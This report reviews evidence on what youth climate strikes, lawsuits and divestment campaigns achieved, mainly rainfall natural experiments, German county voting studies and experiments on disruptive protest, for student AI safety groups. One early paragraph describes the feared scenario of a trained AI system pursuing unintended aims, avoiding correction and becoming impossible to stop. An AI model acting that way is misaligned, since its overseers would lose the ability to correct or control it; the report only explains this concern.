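# What Youth Climate Activism Achieved, and What Student AI Safety Groups Can Take from It

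## The two movements, and what counts as a result

Youth climate activism is campaigning by school pupils, students and other young people for faster cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Its best-known form is the school strike, in which pupils skip lessons to demonstrate. The best-known network, Fridays for Future (FFF), grew from the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg's protest in Stockholm in August 2018. Young people have also sued governments over climate policy, campaigned in elections and pressed universities to sell their shares in oil and coal companies.

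Student AI safety groups are newer and far smaller than youth climate groups. They are led by students or people under about 25, and they aim to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does serious harm. Some train researchers, and others lobby or protest. AI protesters and climate groups already work together. The US group Irreplaceable called a walkout for 20 October 2026, mostly on university campuses, to demand a freeze on AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page listed the Campus Climate Network and the Sunrise Movement as partners. Sunrise is a youth climate organisation launched in 2017. From late 2018 it campaigned for the Green New Deal, a plan for large public spending on clean energy and jobs. Anyone who borrows the climate movement's methods has reason to ask which of them changed anything, and how to tell.

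### Youth climate activism since 2010

In the 2000s, American students who cared about the climate mostly worked on their own campuses, asking for efficient heating or a few solar panels. Nick Engelfried, an organiser who interviewed more than 100 of the movement's leaders, describes what changed in Waging Nonviolence's *6 lessons for climate activists in turbulent times*. Around 2012 attention moved to fossil fuel divestment, which meant making universities sell their investments in coal, oil and gas companies and treating the industry itself as the opponent. The idea came from Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, where students had travelled to West Virginia and seen what mining companies do when they blast the tops off mountains to reach coal. The student archive page *October 2010 Swarthmore Mountain Justice forms* (2022) dates the campaign to October 2010, while Global Nonviolent Action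 Database's *Pitzer College Students Win Fossil Fuel Divestment 2012-2014* puts its start in 2011. It spread slowly until the campaign group 350.org went on a national speaking tour in late 2012. Just over a month into the wider drive, The Nation counted campaigns on more than 190 campuses and reported that two small colleges had already divested.

The lawsuits began at about the same time. Julia Olson, an American lawyer, founded Our Children's Trust in 2010 to represent young people in court. Olson (2025) recalls in *The Birth of Our Children's Trust* that its clients started legal actions in all 50 states and against the federal government on 4 May 2011. They argued that the atmosphere is a public trust, something a government holds for future generations and must protect. Olson chose to represent only children because they had the most to lose and the least political power. The young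 plaintiffs in one of the organisation's later cases, *Held v. Montana*, won at trial in 2023.

Mass protest came later. In July 2018 a teenagers' group called Zero Hour held marches across the United States, drawing a few hundred people in Washington. *How young climate activists built a mass movement to be reckoned with* (Engelfried, Resilience, 2022) credits those marches and the student campaign against gun violence with helping to inspire Thunberg, who began her sit-in outside the Swedish parliament a month later. Pupils in other countries copied her protest on Fridays. On 15 March 2019 they held a global strike, which *Three Years After First Global School Strike, Youth Climate Movement Is Growing* (Truthout, 2022) estimates drew 1.4 million people in 128 countries. Participation peaked that September, with estimates ranging from four million to nearly eight million people.

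The pandemic did a great deal of damage to FFF, whose whole method was to fill streets every week. In 2020 it could not, and Thunberg asked supporters to post their protests online instead (Euronews, 2023). But in Germany, where the movement was especially strong, turnout had started to fall before the first lockdown. Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues, in an assessment for the political science blog The Loop, attribute this to familiarity, since a school strike that had once seemed subversive was no longer news. The weekly strikes never came back. From 2021 a more radical German group, Last Generation, drew media attention with road blockades that needed only a handful of people. By early 2024 FFF in Germany was supporting a strike by public transport workers, and DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024) asked whether anything could halt its decline.

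People still turn out in large numbers for climate marches, but less often for school strikes. The preprint *Structured Attenuation in Climate Activism From 2016 to Early 2026* (2026) argues that activists carried on in courts, local campaigns and institutions but lost the ability to appear everywhere at once. It suggests five causes: overreliance on Thunberg as a symbol, the usual decline after a peak, scattered tactics, harsher treatment by police and courts, and selective news coverage. Its review of earlier studies and press reports makes these causes plausible but doesn't show how much each one mattered. Recent turnout is consistent with this account. In November 2026 some 3,000 people joined the climate strike in Hamburg, and *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (Gräff and Böhm, 2026) reported that crowds in both cities were smaller than they used to be. A month earlier, tens of thousands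 marched in Brussels (Digital Journal, *Tens of thousands urge climate action at Brussels demo*, 2026). By late summer *The Loud Majority* (We Don't Have Time, 2026), a campaign that tracks climate marches, had listed six that year with at least 10,000 people, based on organisers' figures.

### What student AI safety groups worry about

The fear particular to these groups is loss of control. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with aims somewhat different from the ones they intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that can plan over long periods, operate computers and outdo people at most tasks could pursue its own aims, avoid correction and be impossible to stop. A second worry is that people could deliberately misuse a capable system, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The third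 is concentration of power. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, whoever controls the strongest systems needs far less cooperation from everyone else and may be very hard to remove.

Some people who build these systems share the fear. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. It also quotes Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The organisers chose these quotes to draw people to a demonstration, so they are not evidence of what the typical researcher believes, but they do show that the protesters did not invent the concern.

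The groups vary widely in what they do. In some, students meet to read research papers, and some of those students go on to careers in the field. Others work on policy, such as Encode Justice, a youth group that had 800 members in 30 countries in 2023. TIME reported that people were already comparing it to the youth climate movement. There are also street protests, which have broader themes. Before the October walkout, NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as the speakers' expected subjects. A student who walks out over jobs may want quite different things from a government than a student who reads papers about loss of control, which matters when judging whether either got what they wanted.

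### The ladder of outcomes

In this report, an outcome is a change that would not have happened without the movement. This excludes much of what organisers celebrate. If parliament would have passed a law anyway, that law is not an outcome of an earlier march, even a large one.

Outcomes differ in how close they lie to what the movement finally wants, and it helps to set them out as a ladder.

| Rung | Climate example | AI example |
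|---|---|---|
| Participation | Pupils join a strike | Students walk out or finish a reading course |
| Public attention | More news stories and web searches about climate | The same for AI risk |
| Opinion | More voters name climate as a main problem | More adults want slower AI development |
| Votes | A Green party gains seats | Candidates who promise AI regulation win |
| Law | A statute limits emissions | A statute requires outside tests of AI models |
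| Emissions or company conduct | Power stations burn less coal | A company delays or drops a dangerous model |

Participation ranks lowest because it is the movement's own activity, which is supposed to cause the other results. It may still have lasting effects on those who take part. Siebler and colleagues point out that FFF politicised many young people, some of whom already hold positions of influence. Not every campaign moves through the levels in order. A lawsuit targets the law directly, and a divestment campaign targets an institution's conduct, with changes in public opinion as a by-product.

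*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and news coverage in its favour. The evidence was moderate for effects on votes, on what politicians say and on the finances of carbon-intensive companies, and only suggestive for effects on policy and emissions. Most of the studies measured intermediate results, and most came from the United States and Western Europe. The Commons Library, an Australian library for activists, concludes in a summary with the same title that climate activism "generally works". That is fair for public opinion and news coverage. For policy and emissions, the review leaves open whether the effects are small or researchers have not found a good way to measure them.

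Measuring the effect of protest on national laws and emissions fails for practical reasons. Germany has some 400 counties, so a researcher can compare those where many young people went on strike with those where few did. But a national climate law passes once, in one parliament, and there is no second country that differs only in its protesters to compare it with. Later outcomes also have more causes. A protest can put a topic in the next day's newspaper almost by itself, but whether a law passes also depends on elections, lobbyists, energy prices and the preferences of a few legislators. Emissions respond over decades, too late to trace the change back to a protest.

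The Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, shows how hard it is to tell what a movement caused. Engelfried writes in Waging Nonviolence that there is hardly any doubt the law would never have existed without grassroots pressure. In Resilience, he compares 2022 with 2009 and 2010, when Democrats had larger majorities in Congress but failed to pass a climate bill. In 2022, after years of youth organising, every Democratic senator voted for one. But much else had changed by then. Solar panels and batteries had become far cheaper, and the new law relied on subsidies, whereas the earlier bill would have capped emissions. The movement may well have mattered, but we can't tell how much from a before-and-after comparison.

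A more modest claim of this kind concerns Insulate Britain, a group that blocked British motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. Mentions of insulation in the press and in Parliament rose sharply. Researchers whose work the Commons Library summarises estimated a 10% chance that the group brought the government's insulation package forward by about a year. The estimate depends heavily on judgement, but it compares what happened with a specific alternative, in which the package arrives about a year later.

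### The counterfactual problem

At every level of result, the difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the activism. The effect of school strikes on the Green vote in one German county is V₁ − V₀, where V₁ is the Greens' vote share after the strikes and V₀ is the share they would have won in the same county, at the same election, if nobody had gone on strike. Anyone can look up V₁, but researchers have to estimate V₀, the counterfactual, from other data because it can't be observed.

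Comparing a county that had many strikers with one that had few is misleading. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), who studied Germany's 2019 strikes in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, point out that where people already care about the environment, more children protest and more adults vote Green. In an invented example, the Greens rise from 20% to 30% in a university town where 2,000 pupils strike, and from 8% to 10% in a mining district where 100 do. The strikes would seem to be worth several points even if a drought had alarmed the townspeople and the Greens would have reached 30% there without any protest. In that case, the strikes had no effect on the town's vote, and the same alarm led children to strike and their parents to vote Green.

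Comparing changes in the vote, as the invented case does, is better than comparing levels because it removes lasting differences between towns, such as an old loyalty to the Greens. But it doesn't remove differences in how quickly concern is growing. Comparing a whole country with itself a year earlier has the same flaw. The share of Germans who named environmental protection as one of the most pressing political issues rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019, as Fabel and colleagues note, but 2019 was also a year of record heat. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because alarming news about an AI system can fill a student group's meeting and worry the general public in the same week.

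The kinds of evidence on these movements deal with the missing V₀ differently, and some don't deal with it at all. Natural experiments use an accident, such as rain on a strike day, that changed turnout for reasons unrelated to politics. They come closest to measuring what real protests did, but only if the accident affected the result in no other way, which nobody can test directly. In controlled experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read about or watch a protest, so they can be confident about cause, but only for a brief exposure and usually for answers given soon afterwards. Surveys of strikers and young voters show who took part and what they believed, but seldom whether taking part changed them.

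Court records show exactly what judges ordered and why, but not what a government would have done if nobody had sued. Campaign histories can trace the steps from a sit-in to a law, which no experiment can, but participants often wrote them, and each covers a single case. Case studies of organisations show how a group recruited and lost people, but not whether its growth changed anything outside the group. Records of AI protests give dates, demands and crowd sizes, and most of the protests are too recent for anyone to have measured what followed.

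## Natural experiments on the school strikes

The movement chose one date for the global school strike, 15 March 2019, so local organisers could not postpone it when the forecast was bad. Some towns had rain and others stayed dry, and researchers have made much use of this difference. Rain kept people at home however much their town cared about the climate, so comparing rainy and dry towns offers a way to estimate what would have happened if fewer people had joined the strike.

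### How the rainfall method works

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 counties usually get about the same amount of rain in mid-March, and on the day of the strike it rains in half of them. In the dry counties 2.0% of the population joins a strike, and in the wet ones 1.6%. At an election two months later the Greens gain 6.0 points in the dry counties and 5.8 in the wet ones. Rain has cut turnout by 0.4 points of the population and the Green vote by 0.2 points. If rain could change votes only by keeping people away from the strike, then the missing strikers explain the missing votes, and one extra point of turnout yields

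0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 points of vote.

The researcher compares counties where it rained on the day of the strike with counties where it stayed dry, rather than enthusiastic counties with indifferent ones. A university town is as likely to have rain that day as a mining district with the same climate, so the Green vote without any strike, the unobservable V₀, should be the same on average in both groups.

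Researchers can check part of this. They can use attendance records to see whether rain lowered turnout, and they can test whether rain on the day of a strike predicts votes in elections held years earlier, which it shouldn't. Because wetter regions may also differ politically from drier ones, researchers compare places with similar usual rainfall.

The method assumes that rain affects votes only through the protest. This assumption, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction, can fail. Germany had a severe drought in 2018, so a wet March might have left voters slightly less anxious about the climate. If that alone lowered the Green vote by 0.1 of the 0.2 points in the example, the strikes account for only the other 0.1, and the true yield is 0.25 points, half the first answer. A small direct effect of rain on votes causes a large error because the method divides by a small number.

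In a 2024 critique, the political scientist Jonathan Mellon listed many ways rain might affect an outcome directly. Marini and Nocito (2025), in *Climate Activism Favors Pro-environmental Consumption*, respond that rain on one particular day falls within the exceptions Mellon allows, which seems reasonable for an election two months later. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024), in *From Streets to Ballots*, warn that organisers whose turnout suffers from bad weather may hold another protest a few weeks later, allowing the wet towns to catch up. They therefore prefer to study a protest with a date fixed in advance and an election soon afterwards. The March 2019 strike, followed by a European election in May, fits well.

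The result also applies only to strikers whose attendance depends on the weather. Committed activists turn up whatever the weather, so the method can't measure what they achieve.

### Germany: strikes and the Green vote

The most thorough study of the strikes is by Fabel and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Nobody knew how many people from each German county had taken part, so they began by asking every local authority for its list of registered climate protests in 2019, and 44% replied. They added protests from FFF's website and social media posts, which brought the total to 3,906, with at least one in 93% of counties.

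The researchers estimated the number of strikers from mobile phone data. Teralytics, a data company, supplied daily counts of journeys within and between German counties, derived from phones on the O2 network and scaled up to the whole population. For each pair of counties, the researchers subtracted the usual number of journeys from the number on a strike day and treated the excess as strikers. If 10,000 people usually travel from county A to county B and 10,600 do so on the day of a strike in B (again, invented figures), the measure records 600 strikers from A. The excess will include some people travelling for other reasons, such as shopping. But the estimates agreed well with crowd sizes that local authorities had reported, and the same technique could predict the number of away fans at football matches.

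They then calculated the change in the Green vote since the previous election of the same type. The data cover 960 county results from the European election of May 2019, the federal election of September 2021 and the state elections in between. Within the same state and the same election, the Greens gained 0.76 points more in counties where strike participation was one standard deviation higher. The Greens' average gain was 5.9 points. (The article gives 0.76 points as 0.5% of the party's earlier average share of 15.4%, but it is about 5%, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.) The strikes had little or no effect on turnout, so the extra Green votes came from people who had supported other parties.

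This comparison still has the weakness of the university town, and rain on 15 March 2019 was one of the checks against it. The estimates vary more than a reader of the abstract might expect:

| Method used by Fabel and colleagues | Extra Green gain per standard deviation of strike activity (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of changes in the vote, phone measure | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
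| Same, counting days with strikes instead | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.76 |
| Rainfall, allowing for similarity between neighbouring counties | 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.85 |
| Same, with strikers per head of population | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| Rainfall, standard method | 2.34 | −0.15 to 4.83 |

The last row is the textbook calculation, essentially the division in the worked example. Its range includes zero, and its size is implausible. Rain falls on whole regions at once and neighbouring counties vote alike, so 400 counties hold much less information than 400 independent trials would. The researchers prefer the two rows above the last, which model the similarity between neighbours, and they attribute the discrepancy to the textbook method's lower precision. That is a fair choice, but the main rainfall estimate only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the direct link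 between rain and the Green vote doesn't meet it (p = 0.092). The rainfall test would not persuade a sceptic on its own, but it doesn't contradict the simpler comparison, which has much more data behind it.

Fabel and colleagues also found that strike counties had not been drifting towards the Greens over the four previous election cycles. One of those cycles included the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which pushed environmental issues up the German agenda. If the counties that later had many strikers simply turned Green whenever the environment was in the news, they should have done so then, but the researchers found no significant sign of it. The test is clever but imprecise, because the estimate for the Fukushima cycle is 0.13 points with a range that reaches 0.66, which is about as large as the effect they attribute to the strikes. Rain on the strike day was unrelated to how counties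 had voted in earlier cycles. When the researchers shuffled participation among counties at random 1,000 times, the results centred on zero.

The most widely repeated figure is that the strikes caused about 7% of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021. It comes from earlier publicity for the research, reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*, where Maria Waldinger, one of the researchers, spoke of a "positive causal link". The journal article doesn't repeat the 7%, and its title refers only to a "relationship". The figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, since 7% of an average gain of 5.9 points is about 0.4 points, roughly what the preferred rainfall method gives for one standard deviation of strike activity.

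The 7% share reflects only the strikes' local effect. The design compares counties within the same state, so it can't measure any effect the strikes had on all of them at once. Voters across Bavaria saw Thunberg on the evening news, for example, whether or not anyone in their county had skipped school. If national coverage mattered more than the local march, the true effect could be several times larger than 7%. But a hot summer may instead explain most of the change that counties had in common, and county data can't settle which explanation is right.

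### How the strikes may have reached voters

Most strikers were too young to vote, so their influence had to come through other people. Fabel and colleagues looked at three routes. These analyses rely on comparisons over time rather than on rain, so their evidence is weaker.

The most interesting evidence suggests that strikers influenced their parents. In a daily telephone poll with 76,563 respondents, people who lived with children under 18 became more likely to say they would switch to the Greens as strike activity in their county grew, by 0.46 points per standard deviation. People without children did not. The whole effect came from respondents aged 31 to 55, who were the most likely to have a child at secondary school, though the poll did not ask the children's ages. Journeys to strikes in other counties were also associated with a larger Green gain at home (0.51 points per standard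 deviation) than local strikes were (0.36), which would be surprising if people had been responding to crowds in their own streets. A rough calculation in the article gives one additional Green vote for every 40 trips to strikes in other counties. Experiments with school lessons have also found that children can raise their parents' concern about climate change.

The second route is through politicians. The researchers collected 288,490 tweets by members of the federal parliament during 2019 and compared each politician's tweets on days with large and small strikes in their constituency. The share of tweets about climate rose by 0.4 percentage points per standard deviation of strike activity, from an average of about 6%. The rise was largest among Green members, at about one point, and smaller among members of the Left party. There was no clear change among the Christian Democrats, Social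 Democrats and Free Democrats. When members of the far-right AfD tweeted about the movement, they mostly attacked it.

Local newspapers carried about 9% more climate articles after days of high strike participation in their area. Some of the increase is reporting on the strikes themselves. Comparing whole years partly avoids this problem. Between 2018 and 2019, papers in areas with more strikers increased their climate coverage more, by about 128 extra articles per standard deviation of participation. This comparison doesn't show whether the papers changed because of the strikers or because their readers had become more interested in climate.

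### Does it help to strike again and again?

FFF was distinctive for striking every Friday, and the political scientist António Valentim has studied whether the repetition mattered. ICS-ULisboa's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, the notice for a talk by Valentim in Lisbon, summarises his argument. Using a separate set of data on German strikes, he compared the change in the Green vote where strikes took place with the change where none did, a method called difference-in-differences. Exposure to strikes raised the Green vote, and repeated exposure raised it further.

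*The Impact of Climate-Based Natural Disasters* (Laffan, Mallock and colleagues, 2025), a summary of research that Valentim co-wrote, puts the gain at 2 to 2.5 points in municipalities that had seen a strike. The analysis covers places with up to 15 strikes. Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which funds climate activism and therefore has an interest in the result, reports a gain of 2.16 points overall and roughly 0.5 points for each additional protest.

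These numbers are much bigger than the 0.4 to 0.8 points in the county study, but the two studies measure different things. Valentim compares places with strikes to places without, while the county figures describe a difference of one standard deviation between counties, nearly all of which had strikes. Part of the gap may also be bias, since towns where pupils organised 15 protests were probably becoming greener faster than towns with none. Half a point per protest would add up to 7.5 points over 15 protests, more than the Greens' whole average gain in the county data. Either the returns shrink as the strikes go on or the most active towns had other reasons to turn Green. The finding that a second and third strike added something is more believable than the estimated size of each addition.

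Valentim found no effect on other environmentally friendly behaviour, which suggests the strikes changed people's votes without changing how they lived.

### Did people become more worried?

Survey timing, like weather, can provide a natural experiment. Germany's large household panel survey runs all year, so some people are interviewed just before a protest and others just after. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) compares answers from the 14 days before and after 17 protest dates between 2016 and 2020, using 24,535 observations. The protests included six global school strikes as well as blockades by more confrontational groups.

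After a protest, the share of people who were at all concerned about the consequences of climate change rose by 1.2 points. For the school strikes alone, the rise was about one point (p = 0.048). These increases are small, but 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015, so only about a fifth of the population could still become concerned. The gain was 1.4 points smaller for every additional ten points of prior concern. For comparison, an earlier study cited in the paper found that an unusually hot or dry spell raised environmental concern by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The protests made some unconcerned people slightly concerned, but did not clearly increase the number who were very concerned.

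Brehm and Gruhl followed the effect for up to eight weeks and found it significant in the first two weeks and again between four and six weeks after the protests. They also tested dates without protests and found no jump in concern around them. Of nine other worries, including pensions and immigration, only concern about crime changed significantly. It rose, perhaps because some of the protests broke the law, or perhaps by chance.

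The researchers included only protests that reached the evening news of one of the two main public broadcasters, so the result is weak evidence about an ordinary Friday strike with 200 pupils in a market square. Other news from the same weeks may also have affected the estimate. The September 2019 strike came three days before a United Nations climate summit at which Thunberg spoke, and the November one came a day after the European Parliament declared a climate emergency. The researchers controlled for the annual UN climate conferences and for elections, and dropping any single protest left the estimate between 1.0 and 1.6 points, but these checks don't fully separate the effect of a strike from that of other events in the same week.

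Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, found that this worry can be justified. The study used the same panel survey but a stricter design, comparing people in cities where the road-blocking group Last Generation protested in 2022 with people interviewed on the same days in cities without a protest. Support for the Greens and concern about the climate rose one or two days before the protests, then subsided. The protests themselves had no significant effect. Streyczek attributes the earlier rise to some piece of news that stirred both the activists and the public.

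The null result is weak evidence because only 29 protests met the criteria, with 1,068 people interviewed in the affected cities. The effect on Green support could be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven. The rise before the protest is more useful for interpreting the other studies. It doesn't overturn the one-point rise after school strikes, since Brehm and Gruhl got slightly larger estimates when they left out up to a week before each protest. But their design has no comparison group of unaffected cities. Streyczek also cites work by Gethin and Pons, who found that most major protests in recent American history did not shift public opinion, probably because they received little news coverage. FFF in 2019 may be an exception.

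### Evidence from the rest of Europe

Hussain and colleagues applied the rainfall approach to regions across Europe. Green parties did better at the May 2019 European election in regions where a strike was held on 15 March and the afternoon was drier. Radical-right parties also did better there, and their gains were larger. The researchers interpret this as polarisation, with the same march attracting some voters and provoking others.

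A backlash would matter a great deal to anyone planning a strike, but the evidence for one is thin. The regressions compare the level of each party's vote instead of its change since the last election. The listed controls are education and usual March rainfall, with none for country. A dry day in a country where the radical right was already strong would produce the same pattern without any backlash. In the German county data, which do compare changes within the same state, the AfD lost votes where strike participation was higher. That analysis doesn't use rain and so has problems of its own, but its design is better.

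Their evidence on attention is firmer. In the United States they compared about 200 television markets day by day and found that climate protests raised Google searches for climate change less when it rained. The working paper *Raising Awareness of Climate Change* (2024) compared how well strikes, unusual temperatures and major political events predicted such searches across European regions, and found that the size of the strikes was the best predictor over a few weeks. Prediction alone doesn't show that the strikes caused the searches, but together the two findings make it likely that large strikes lead people to look up climate change.

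*Global Networks, Local Protests* (Böken, 2023) examines how a protest by one Swedish teenager spread to so many countries. It follows 1,508 European regions for 71 weeks, from September 2018 to December 2019. Facebook's parent company publishes an index of how likely people in any two regions are to be friends on the site. Böken used it to calculate each region's exposure to protests in regions where its people had friends, counting only regions in other countries so that local disputes shared by neighbouring regions would not distort the result.

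Unusual weather in Barcelona changes the size of Barcelona's protest, but it has no obvious way to affect what pupils in a linked region abroad do a week later, except through what they hear from Barcelona. Weather could still move between regions, so Böken controlled for local weather. A one standard deviation rise in exposure to protests elsewhere raised the chance of a local protest in the following week by 2.25 percentage points, slightly more than doubling the usual 1.92%. Exposure to protests a week in the future had no effect in the main specification, as one would expect if exposure causes protests.

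On average, a region that protested in a given week set off protests in 0.28 other regions the next week through friendships across borders. If the strikes had spread only this way, they would have died out, like an infection that each patient passes on to fewer than one other person. One protest would lead to 0.28 more, those to about 0.08, and the chain would add only about 0.4 protests in total. Cross-border friendships still added perhaps eight or nine regions in a typical week, but common strike dates, television and friendships within each country must have caused most of the other protests.

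Exposure to foreign strikes had a stronger effect in regions whose people had relatively few friendships with each other, and in the most populous tenth of regions, where organising is harder. Böken interprets this as online ties standing in for missing local ones. The effect didn't depend on whether the country had an established Green party. Regions more exposed to foreign strikes also voted more for environmental parties in May 2019.

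### What politicians said afterwards

Several researchers have looked for a response to climate protests in what politicians said. *The impact of local protests on political elite communication*, by Schürmann, covers 292,949 Facebook posts and 43,644 parliamentary debates in Germany from September 2017 to February 2020. Barrie, Fleming and Rowan studied political speech in Britain around climate protests from 2017 to 2019, and Fabel and colleagues cite their study as support for an effect on social media outside Germany.

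Hussain and colleagues examined the official record of the British parliament. Members whose constituencies had more climate protests after 2019 used climate terms more often in their speeches, even after accounting for their earlier use of those terms, and spoke about climate in a more positive tone. The link was clearest for Labour members. The researchers acknowledge that they could not use a chance event like rain to isolate the protests' effect, because rain on one day doesn't determine how many protests a constituency has in a year. Growing local concern could explain both the protests and the speeches.

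The evidence from German tweets comes from a better design, but a tweet takes little effort. A Green politician who posts about the climate on the day of a strike may only be greeting the strikers. None of this work connects a speech or a post to a vote in parliament, so it can't explain how Germany got its climate law.

### Did the strikes change what people bought?

The Italian study is the only one of these to examine emissions. Marini and Nocito obtained records of nearly 10 million second-hand car sales between January 2017 and February 2020. They used second-hand sales because those records give the exact purchase date, whereas new-car records give only the registration date, which can be months later. They compared 273 municipalities that held a strike on 15 March 2019 with those that held none that year, and used rain on the day as the chance event for their natural experiment.

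After the strike, people in the striking towns bought fewer cars, and the cars they bought emitted about a quarter of a standard deviation less CO₂ per kilometre. The share of low-emission cars rose and that of high-emission cars fell. Buyers moved from diesel to petrol, but not to electric cars, and environmental volunteering didn't increase. Marini and Nocito conclude that most buyers had not become greener but were protecting themselves against stricter rules they expected the protests to bring, such as bans on older diesels in city centres. Buyers aged 18 to 25, however, bought fewer cars and avoided diesel without switching to another type, which looks more like conviction.

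The explanation is appealing because it means protest can affect people who don't agree with it, but the size of the result is a problem, because it is very large for a response to one Friday's demonstration. The number of cars bought fell by about half a standard deviation, or between 15% and 40%, depending on whose variation is used for the conversion.

A likely reason is that the method divides by a small number. By the study's own counts, about 3.9% of dry municipalities held a strike and about 2.3% of rainy ones did, a gap of 1.6 points. Dividing by 0.016 multiplies any difference in car sales between rainy and dry towns by about 60, including differences unrelated to the strike. The actual calculation is more careful. It weights towns by population, removes differences between provinces, and also measures strikes by attendance, but it still depends on the same small gap. In addition,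 a used diesel that goes unsold in Turin may be sold elsewhere. The direction of the effect may be right, but its magnitude should not be used to estimate what strikes do to emissions.

### How long the effects lasted

Most of these studies cover short periods. Böken's spillover estimates cover the following week, the concern study covers eight weeks, and the Italian data end eleven months after the strike. The German election study covers the longest period. Fabel and colleagues found that the link with strike activity was about the same size in the 2019 elections as in those of 2020 and 2021, even though the pandemic had displaced climate from the front pages by then. If the strikes had only drawn attention to climate temporarily, the effect should have faded.

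A study by Hungerman and Moorthy, which Marini and Nocito summarise, suggests that the effects may last for decades. Places with bad weather on the first Earth Day in 1970 later had weaker support for the environment and more carbon monoxide in the air, and babies born there in the following decades had a higher risk of congenital abnormalities. These are very large effects to attribute to one rainy day, and over decades the rain could easily be related to something else that influenced the outcomes. The finding would need comparable results from other protests to be convincing.

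Nearly all the strikes in these studies took place in 2019, the movement's best year. Fabel and colleagues warn that the same turnout might have had less effect outside Germany, which then had a Green party with local branches in many towns, a voting system that rewards small parties and a public that already took climate change seriously. They also note that they studied the movement before its leaders began to speak on subjects other than the climate. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* reported 2,000 to 3,000 people at the strike before the 2025 federal election, against about 20,000 before the 2021 election. By 2025, many young voters had also left the Greens. The studies estimate the effect of additional strikers when the movement was new, growing and constantly in the news, and nobody has yet measured the effect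 of strikes since then.

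## Controlled experiments on protest tactics and on who joins

The controlled experiments randomly assign people to read about different protests. Most are about disruptive protest, which interrupts other people's activities, for example by blocking a road.

### Attention and sympathy

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. It defines a protest as extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the movement campaigned for animal rights, against Donald Trump or against abortion. Support fell because participants identified less with the protesters, meaning they felt less that the protesters were people like themselves. In the later experiments,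 participants judged extreme actions immoral, felt less connected to the movement, and then identified with it less.

The dilemma is that such actions also win publicity and can put pressure on institutions. The six experiments measured only the loss of sympathy, and the researchers relied on earlier work for the gain in attention. Activists may not know that these actions lose them sympathy. An earlier draft, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, describes two further studies in which self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected them to win popular support.

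The largest experiment on climate protest comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a representative sample of 8,001 citizens, some of whom read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about extreme actions were less supportive of the activist group, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme actions.

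The fall in support for policies matters most, because a group can tolerate being unpopular if its cause doesn't suffer. Other researchers did not find that fall. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Some participants read about a rally with placards, others about activists who blockaded property and sprayed paint on it. The more extreme protest turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. In a survey experiment on mass road blockades, Joly likewise found that people disliked the tactic but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals.

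Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. With 511 people in two equal groups, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or larger, while with 8,001 people in five equal groups they can detect effects of about a tenth. The smaller studies could therefore have missed a small but real loss of support for the cause.

Surveys that ask people directly how protests affect their views give gloomier results, which are probably less reliable. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive non-violent protest lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said it raised their support. Even among Democrats, more reported a decrease (27%) than an increase (21%). But when the same researchers ran an experiment, reading about such protests did not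 change what people believed about climate change. Respondents who say a blockade reduced their support for the cause may mostly be expressing dislike of the protesters.

### Is the attention worth it?

James Ozden, who later co-wrote a study of a British motorway blockade, has a good objection to the first of these experiments, *Feinberg et al., 2020*. Everyone in the experiment sees the protest, whereas in real life hardly anyone hears about an ordinary march. A tactic that persuades a smaller share of its viewers can still persuade more people if many more see it.

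Suppose, for illustration, that a million people hear about a march and 2% of them become more supportive, while 20 million hear about a blockade and 0.5% become more supportive. The march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade gains 100,000. But if the blockade instead makes 0.5% of its viewers less supportive, it loses 100,000 supporters, and its wider reach has made the loss larger. Ozden's argument therefore holds only if the average viewer of a disruptive protest ends up at least slightly more favourable than someone who saw no protest. In the French experiment, which included a control group that saw no protest, the average viewer ended up less favourable.

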